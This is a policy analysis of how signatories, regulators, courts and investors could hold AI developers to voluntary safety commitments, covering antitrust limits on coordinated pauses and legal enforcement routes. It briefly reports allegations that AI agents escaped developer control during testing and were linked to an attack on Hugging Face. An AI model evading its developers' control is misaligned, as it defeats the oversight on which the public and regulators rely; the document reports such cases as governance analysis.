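The best explanation is probably that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours breathe most of its pollution. Companies already wanted fewer accidents, so shared advice on preventing them was useful, as Chayes and Chayes would predict. Cutting pollution mostly benefited other people, so the programme needed the enforcement that Downs and colleagues recommend. AI developers will probably also be quicker to adopt one another's methods for preventing model theft than to accept delays that mainly protect the public.

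These studies are much better evidence than the high scores that Frontier Model Forum members received on the White House commitments, because King and Lenox followed the same plants over several years.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside certification in 2005. Independent auditors must confirm that each member's management system meets the programme's standard. Companies can no longer rely on grading themselves, and anyone can check whether a member has failed to get its certificate.

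Neither pollution study can show whether pollution fell as a result, because the data in both end before 2005. Any later comparison has to account for the 2008 recession and changes in membership. There is also reason to doubt that pollution fell, because the auditors certify a company's system for setting and reviewing pollution targets, and a company can have an orderly system and still set weak targets. The Accord's auditors could face the same limitation, since they check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended".

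### Nuclear operators grade one another in private

The strongest case for industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

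Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, watches operators at work and inspects equipment and records. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades confidential so that staff will talk openly about mistakes, but it shares them with the chief executives of all the companies at an annual meeting, where INPO's president ranks the plants. The opinion of these executives matters most to a plant's management, and those with bad plants have to sit among their peers while the rankings are announced.

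Shame works unusually well among nuclear plant operators because an accident at one plant threatens all the others. After Three Mile Island, operators expected that another serious accident could turn the public against nuclear power. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

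INPO cannot fine a plant or close it, but other organisations can penalise the operator. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a reactor to shut down. Leaving INPO would therefore mean losing insurance and attracting the regulator's attention, so an operator could hardly withdraw as Canada did from Kyoto.

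#### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO depended on this support. For several years in the 1980s, INPO gave the plant bad grades, and its inspectors repeatedly warned the owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, in private about poor management. The company promised improvements but made few.

On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A closed plant costs its owner a lot of money every day. The company drew up a recovery plan, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) judged that it did not address senior management's failings. In early 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company an assessment that called the plant an embarrassment to the industry. Within weeks the company's president resigned and its chief executive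 announced his retirement. The NRC later fined the company $1.25 million, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

INPO's inspectors had found the problem years before the NRC acted, and after the shutdown they pushed for changes beyond the control room. But the company could ignore them while the plant was earning money. Embedded evaluators at AI developers are in roughly the position INPO was in before the shutdown, because they can observe a good deal but have no power to shut anything down.

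After INPO began, emergency automatic shutdowns at American nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, and output rose from 56% of the reactors' maximum to about 88%. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but nobody knows how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had strong commercial reasons to keep reactors running. Every operator belongs to INPO, so, unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare them with.

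### Which features made the difference

| Agreement | Can outsiders or peers check it? | Can a member avoid the cost of a breach? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC quotas | Yes, by estimating output | Usually; apart from price wars there is little cost | Little from 1982 to 2009; perhaps more recently |
| Kyoto targets | Yes, through reported emissions | Yes, by leaving or declining the next target | Hard to tell; most of the surplus came from easy targets |
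| Paris climate plans | Partly | There is no formal penalty | Hard to tell; clean energy also became cheaper |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Only in part; members graded themselves | Yes | Not for pollution; apparently yes for accidents |
| Tanker equipment rules | Yes, in port | No, unless the ship avoids those ports | Yes |
| INPO | Yes, through peer inspections | No, because of the insurer and the NRC | Probably yes |

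Precise promises that outsiders could check were not enough on their own to secure compliance. OPEC's quotas were as clear as any promise in the table, but members exceeded them almost every month. The agreements that most plausibly changed expensive behaviour, those for tankers and nuclear plants, also gave somebody control over something members needed, such as entry to a port, insurance or permission to operate. NATO's spending pledge fits this pattern because the members slowest to meet it feared losing American protection.

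Members needed much less pressure where they already wanted the result. Chemical companies reduced accidents without any sanctions, and Greece repaired its emissions records after losing its trading rights for a few months. This suggests that an AI agreement could use advice and deadlines for promises that require little sacrifice or protect the company itself, such as better security. A promise to delay a profitable model needs a consequence that the company cannot escape by leaving the agreement. No AI developer currently depends on a body like the nuclear insurer, though a large customer or a supplier of computing power could play a similar role.

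Six agreements are a very small sample, and these are famous ones, not a random selection. Only the studies of OPEC and Responsible Care compared members with outsiders. The tanker rules and INPO combined good inspection with an unavoidable penalty, so they cannot show how well either would work without the other. No case in the table had a heavy penalty and poor inspection. The evidence is strong enough to cast doubt on any agreement that relies on goodwill to make members do something expensive, but too thin to predict how large a penalty AI developers would need.

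## What the remaining members can lawfully do

When a developer breaks a voluntary commitment, the other signatories can respond in roughly six ways, ranging from a private question to a new agreement without that developer. None of these requires an expulsion rule. But the signatories are competitors, and American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to do together. Agreeing on a response can be unlawful even if each company could lawfully choose it alone.

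### Six responses, from mildest to harshest

| Response | Cost to the defector | Cost to the others | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Some staff time; it can no longer claim that nobody asked | Almost none | The company stalls |
| Joint request for an explanation | It has to give all its rivals the same answer | Legal advice; friction with a business partner | Members with lapses of their own refuse to sign |
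| Published finding | Lost trust among customers, recruits and officials | A possible libel suit; scrutiny of their own records | The finding is false, or looks like an attack on a competitor |
| Partial exclusion from shared information | Fewer warnings and less influence | They lose the defector's information in return | The defector's users suffer, or the defector sues |
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Its rivals stop restraining themselves | They lose the safety benefits too | Everyone stops complying |
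| New agreement without the defector | It loses a say in the rules and the credit for signing | Months of negotiation; they accept limits that it escapes | The defector takes customers from the more careful members |

Members should usually start by asking the company privately, because what looks like a breach may only be a lack of evidence that the company complied. A yes-or-no question with a date for the reply works best. A request for "an update on progress" lets the company answer without revealing anything.

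A joint request is harder to ignore than one from a single member, but the signatories need to have kept the commitment themselves. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, several other developers were open to similar criticism. Members can reduce this problem by including their own answers to the question in the letter.

A published finding is more credible if it comes from an evaluator that doesn't sell a competing model. Whoever publishes it should state only what the evidence proves, such as a missed deadline, and let readers decide whether the company is reckless.

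Members that partially exclude a defector, as NATO members did with Portugal and Turkey, should withhold early research results or a role in drafting standards. They should keep sharing warnings about attacks, because those warnings protect the defector's users.

If the other five also withdrew from the commitment, they would hurt themselves as well as the defector, so they could withhold help from the defector instead. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in 2025. If developers made such exchanges a regular commitment, one of them could stop testing a defector's models without weakening its own safeguards.

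A new agreement makes most sense when the defector never intended to comply, because the other members then lose little by continuing without it. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning could provide one. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees the body would have to come about without the US government leading the effort.

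The more a company gains from a breach, the more severe the response must be to deter it. If a breach is worth *g* and the other members notice it with probability *q*, an immediate one-off penalty deters it only if it costs the company at least *g/q*. In the earlier example with two developers, each earned 3 per release cycle by complying, and a developer that skipped an audit gained 0.2. If the other developer notices one breach in four, a penalty of 0.8 is enough, which is about a quarter of one cycle's profit. Bad publicity might cost that much. A developer that released a model it had promised to hold back gained 10, so the penalty would have to be 40, or more than 13 cycles of profit. None of the six responses is likely to cost a large developer close to that much.

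### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. But courts treat some agreements as unlawful *per se*, without weighing their benefits. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. A joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because the developers would be agreeing to release fewer products or release them later.

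Losing such a case is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue regardless of federal officials' views, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

A plaintiff has to prove that an agreement existed, so a developer can safely pause by itself. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the dilemma this creates. A pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify one another of dangerous test results, verify that the others have stopped, and agree on consequences for defection, but these steps also help to prove an unlawful agreement and its terms. The Accord's lack of penalties weakens it but probably also makes it easier for the signatories' lawyers to accept.

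Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned its engineers from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would endanger the public, which the court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, but a cautious company lawyer would not rely on that.

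Partial exclusion may also raise a group boycott problem, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with another company. Madhavi Singh discusses this problem in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. She argues that denying outsiders the model and the group's shared knowledge could count as a concerted refusal to deal, which can be unlawful per se. The outsiders in her example had broken no promise, so members would at least have a better reason to exclude a defector.

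In the closest Supreme Court precedent, from 1985, a cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically unlawful unless the expelled shop first showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. This is only partly reassuring for AI developers, because the largest ones together probably have market power and a rival may need warnings about attacks. A written rule that applies to every member, a chance to reply and automatic readmission would all make an exclusion easier to defend.

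If all the remaining members agreed to stop complying, they could also break the law. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who warns that a joint decision not to adopt safety measures could count as manipulating quality. On a similar theory, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. If one AI developer breaks its promise, each of the others should therefore decide separately whether to keep its own.

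Questions about past compliance are much less risky, but a meeting about a missed audit could turn into a discussion of other matters. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists release timing, model capabilities and investment in training among the subjects whose discussion comes closest to an antitrust violation.

### Is careful cooperation already lawful?

Many antitrust specialists think developers exaggerate the antitrust risk. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to Mondaq. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission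 (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

Most of these arguments concern sharing information and testing models together. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under this doctrine, companies can accept a restriction that a larger, legitimate project requires. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a side effect.

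That advice is sensible for a real testing programme that happens to delay a release by a month, but it would be much less useful for an agreement whose main purpose is delay, because a court would look at what the companies had agreed to do.

There is some evidence that fear of antitrust law has prevented useful cooperation. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. They had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop a bill on the subject. But antitrust is also a convenient excuse for a company that does not want to cooperate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports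 that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it.

#### The exemption request and the federal inquiry

The developers' request for an exemption has drawn many reactions but apparently no formal decision. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because safety conversations are often lawful already, so the companies mainly need an exemption for a joint slowdown.

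Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation together with an antitrust exemption, since both could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). They mostly opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. The Chamber does not name them, so readers cannot check whether any work for companies with a stake in the issue.

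In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The comment period closed in May, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. In September Woodward said the department was considering guidance on AI safety, but neither agency appears to have issued any by early December.

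Even good guidance would provide only partial protection, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the executives' public replies to the essay were part of an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to argue that.

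Only Congress can create an antitrust exemption. A bipartisan bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect developers that share information or coordinate delays to address serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them. As Just Security describes it, the bill would not clearly protect penalties against a member that breaks the agreement, since the other members would have to show that the penalty itself was meant only to reduce a covered risk.

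Until a law passes, developers can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. These reviews often take months. Singh notes that the department worked faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for pausing in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which Felstead analyses. It has five steps:

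1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

The table lists the scheme's four versions from lowest to highest legal risk, in Felstead's view, and shows how well each would probably hold.

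| Version | How it works | Legal risk | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for obeying it | Strong, and it also covers companies that signed nothing |
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because any developer can carry on |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Moderate to high | Fairly strong, with an outside judge |
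| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with one another to commission tests, report failures and pause | High; possibly unlawful per se | Strong on paper |

A court may refuse to enforce an agreement to pause. If a developer broke the agreement and the others sued, that developer could argue that the contract was illegal from the start. If that argument succeeded, the members would have taken on the highest legal risk without gaining an enforceable promise.

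The mutual auditor avoids a direct contract between competitors, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Separate contracts may not be enough to avoid an antitrust claim. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates by using the same pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the hotels allegedly knew their competitors were also giving the software company private data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas a year earlier, so the law is unsettled. An AI auditor would have a much better purpose than raising prices, and Felstead thinks the auditor's independence and objective tests would help developers argue for the rule of reason.

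The auditor could lower the legal risk further by telling the other developers which dangerous capability it found and letting each decide whether to pause. This removes the promise to stop, which is the most legally dangerous part and also the most useful. A careful developer could still act on the information, and an evaluator could later report which developers had carried on. This is probably the best compromise for developers that want to start before Congress acts.

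### Promises that depend on what others do

A developer can also promise to pause if its competitors do. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. "Expect" is a prediction, so Anthropic could continue without strictly breaking its word. But the statement addresses the main fear of a company that would like to slow down, which is doing so alone.

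Conditional promises can fail to produce a pause. Suppose three developers each promise to pause if the other two have paused. All three can keep training forever without breaking their promises, because nobody has met the condition. One of them has to pause first, and it can limit its risk by setting a short period. It might pause for 30 days from 1 March and extend the pause only if an evaluator confirms by the end of the month that both rivals have stopped, so that it loses 30 days if they haven't.

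The condition also needs a clear definition and someone to decide whether it has been met. OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that the charter does not define which projects qualify or when they are close enough. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's agreement, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and assisting one could create an antitrust problem.

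Even a public statement by one company carries some risk if competitors could read it as an offer. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, one of only two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its rival to collude. Its chief executive had told investors that Valassis would raise its prices, but would return to a price war if the rival kept pursuing its customers. The FTC did not claim that the rival had accepted, but Valassis settled. A conditional promise about safety is made for a far better motive, but the more precisely it states what competitors must do, the more it resembles an offer to them. A company can avoid this by making its pause depend on its own test results, but it then loses the assurance that its rivals will stop too.

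### A hypothetical case: no auditor by 31 December

The Accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, CNA reported. Suppose five of them do so and the sixth, F, does not. This case and the dates after 31 December are invented.

On 4 January 2027, each of the other five members separately makes its compliance public by publishing its auditor's name and the scope of the audit. This takes little effort and accuses nobody, but it draws attention to F's silence. The five cannot yet call that silence a breach, because the agreement does not require F to announce its auditor.

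On 5 January, one company sends F a private letter with two questions: "Had you signed a contract with an external auditor by 31 December? If not, when will you?" F has until 15 January to reply. The letter does not mention F's models or release plans.

F's answer determines what happens next. If F has hired an auditor without announcing it, the matter ends there, though the others can encourage F to publish the auditor's name. If F has chosen an auditor and will sign by 31 January, this is a delay, and the five should accept one extension. If F replies that its internal team does the same job, it has misread the promise, which requires an external auditor as well as the team. If F gives that answer or doesn't reply, the next step is justified.

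On 18 January, the five write jointly to F. An antitrust lawyer drafts the letter, attends any meeting and keeps the discussion to the missing auditor. The five ask F for a signed contract by 31 January, the deadline for its board committee to meet, and suggest that the committee reply. They can also send the letter to the White House, which is one of the safer things they can do together because antitrust law generally protects competitors that jointly petition the government.

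*On 1 February, the five publish a finding.* If F still has no auditor and has admitted it, the finding can be one sentence: "F agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and has confirmed that it has not done so." If F never replied, the five can state only that F has not confirmed hiring one. In either case, they should give F two days to correct the draft.

F will probably hire an auditor at this point, since an audit costs little compared with weeks of bad publicity. But it may choose the most lenient one it can find, so the five should ask what the audit will cover as well as who will conduct it.

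If F still refuses in March, the other five can partially exclude it, but they have less to withhold than they may expect, because the Accord and the Frontier Model Forum have different members. Nvidia and xAI already have no access to the Forum's information, and cutting off any of the other four would involve Amazon and Microsoft. If F is Nvidia, some of the others also depend on its chips.

The signatories would do better to start with the Accord's meetings on common standards. They could adopt a rule that only companies with an external auditor may help draft the audit standards. The rule would apply to all six, F could rejoin on the day it signed a contract with an auditor, and the others would still warn F about attacks. They should take legal advice first, and preferably ask the Justice Department for its view, because F could argue that its rivals were writing standards to harm it.

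It would make no sense for the five to dismiss their own auditors in response. They would lose the benefit of the audits, and F would no longer stand out. If they made the decision jointly, they could also face a charge of manipulating quality.

If F has still not complied by summer, the five other companies could sign a more precise version of the audit clause and leave it open to F. Agreeing to accept audits carries less legal risk than agreeing to pause, because it does not directly limit what anyone can train or sell. The new agreement would preserve the audits at the five companies and make clear that F has not accepted the same obligation. F could still train and release models without an external audit, and the five would have no lawful way to stop it by themselves.

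## Using regulators, courts, investors and staff to hold a developer to its word

The five signatories that hired auditors cannot force company F to do the same, but regulators can sue over misleading statements, investors can claim their losses, and customers can cancel contracts. All of them find it easier to act against a false claim than against a promise that a company quietly dropped, so F's statements after the deadline matter as much as its actions.

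| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What they can get | Use against AI developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Usually an order; fines for breaking it | An open investigation |
| California consumer law | Attorney general, local prosecutors, people who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Court orders and refunds; prosecutors can also seek $2,500 per violation | Two lawsuits over safety, no ruling |
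| California's SB 53 | Attorney general only | A breach of the company's own framework, or a misleading statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation | Public allegations, no known case |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal of a model | No known fine |
| Securities law | Investors, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A misleading statement that mattered to investors | Damages or penalties | No known win over a safety promise |
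| Contracts and insurance | Customers, insurers | A broken term or a false answer | Cancellation, damages, loss of cover | Little that is public |
| Staff pressure | Employees | Nothing, though evidence helps | Publicity, resignations, evidence for the other routes | Frequent |

### Misleading claims and the FTC

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

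Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thinks the commission could enforce the Accord this way. Enforcement is most plausible if F makes a specific claim. For example, if F's website says that an independent auditor reviews its safety controls, but F has no auditor, the claim is false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material.

If F has said nothing since the signing, the FTC would have to rely on the Accord, in which the companies say they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, a former government negotiator writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove such a statement false. The text quoted by The Western Journal also includes a firmer sentence, "each of our companies are committed to doing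 this", which the FTC could treat as a claim about F's intentions.

But a company can make a promise sincerely and drop it later. The FTC would probably need documents showing that F never planned to hire an auditor, or a later statement in which F repeated the promise after giving up on it. F could also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its maker's auditor. That defence is weaker for business customers, whom the FTC also protects, because they often have to vet their suppliers.

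The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court barred the commission from using its usual shortcut to recover consumers' money in federal court. Instead, the company typically settles and accepts an order, often for 20 years, not to mislead people about the subject again. Each violation of the order can then bring a fine of more than $50,000. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

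Seven years is a long time in AI development, so the order may matter more than the eventual fine. FTC orders often require outside assessments, so F could be legally required to hire the auditor it had only promised to hire.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It sent both companies civil subpoenas about two weeks later. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for records on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. It also reports that the FTC intends to question senior executives under oath. The marketing materials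 matter because a deception case compares what a company told the public with what its own records show.

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice even when a developer has made no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody. He is also a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But investigations often produce no result, and the one the FTC opened into OpenAI in 2023 has led to no public case.

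### California makes a developer answer for its own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives a frontier safety policy legal force. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the risk assessments they made under the framework. The law separately prohibits misleading statements about compliance, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

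The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February was the law's first public test. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both the law and its own policy by releasing the model without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). No enforcement action over the release has since become public. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models in large-scale internal use.

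The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September, described in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law. Under the framework, OpenAI gives each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

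A checker can confirm that the tiers are missing by reading three documents, whereas the February dispute depended on an ambiguous phrase and on how independently a model could work. But a tier's absence from these documents does not prove that OpenAI never assigned one. The attorney general could find out by asking for the company's internal assessments.

OpenAI replied that the new framework explains how its practices align with regulation, while its Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to The Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document written for the law and another that guides their work. Anyone bringing a complaint has to quote the document written for the law, even if the other contains the stronger promise.

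SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, which takes in that much in about ten minutes. If the attorney general catches one breach in four, a single maximum fine deters only breaches worth less than $250,000. The law probably influences developers more through publicity and the records an investigation can uncover than through fines. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

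Other states have built on this model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits of whether a developer follows its framework. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill before it became law, and that New York had removed a similar audit requirement after industry opposition.

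#### Two lawsuits under older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim is based directly on SB 53.

The second claim is the closest anyone has come to enforcing a developer's safety assurances in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

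California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the statements were misleading. No court has ruled on the allegations.

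In its suit against OpenAI, California is seeking court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so these small penalties can add up to an enormous total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

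Private groups can use the same law, but they can't collect penalties. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. These are all the Accord's signatories except Nvidia. The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to respond to the conduct.

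### What signing the EU Code changes

The EU's AI Act applies to a developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe whether or not it signed the Code of Practice. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, such as documenting its models, respecting copyright and, for the most capable models, reducing severe risks. A developer that hasn't signed must show compliance some other way. The Commission said it would mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, and that other developers could expect more requests for information.

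Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Neither company lost access to the European market. Refusing to sign is not an offence, but it brings more paperwork and closer scrutiny.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined anyone yet. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

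For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, that could deter a breach worth up to $375 million. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the AI Act, which doesn't cover some voluntary promises. For example, if F never creates the board committee that the Accord describes, it has not necessarily broken European law.

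### Investors can sue over what a company told them

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 increased the legal risk of its safety statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued in the offering can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement without proving that Anthropic intended to mislead them. For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, raising $75 billion according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia were already public, so most of the Accord's signatories now answer to stock market investors.

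In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's claims that it had reassured the public about the 737 MAX after a fatal crash while knowing of a continuing safety problem. An AI developer could face a similar case if it told investors it had fully tested a model when it had skipped some tests. A general statement that it takes safety seriously would carry much less legal risk, because courts tend to dismiss such language as salesmanship.

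Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, which is different from taking risks with the public. A listed developer can state in its filings that it may change its safety policy at any time. If it then openly drops a testing promise and its shares rise because the next model will arrive sooner, its investors have lost nothing and have no claim.

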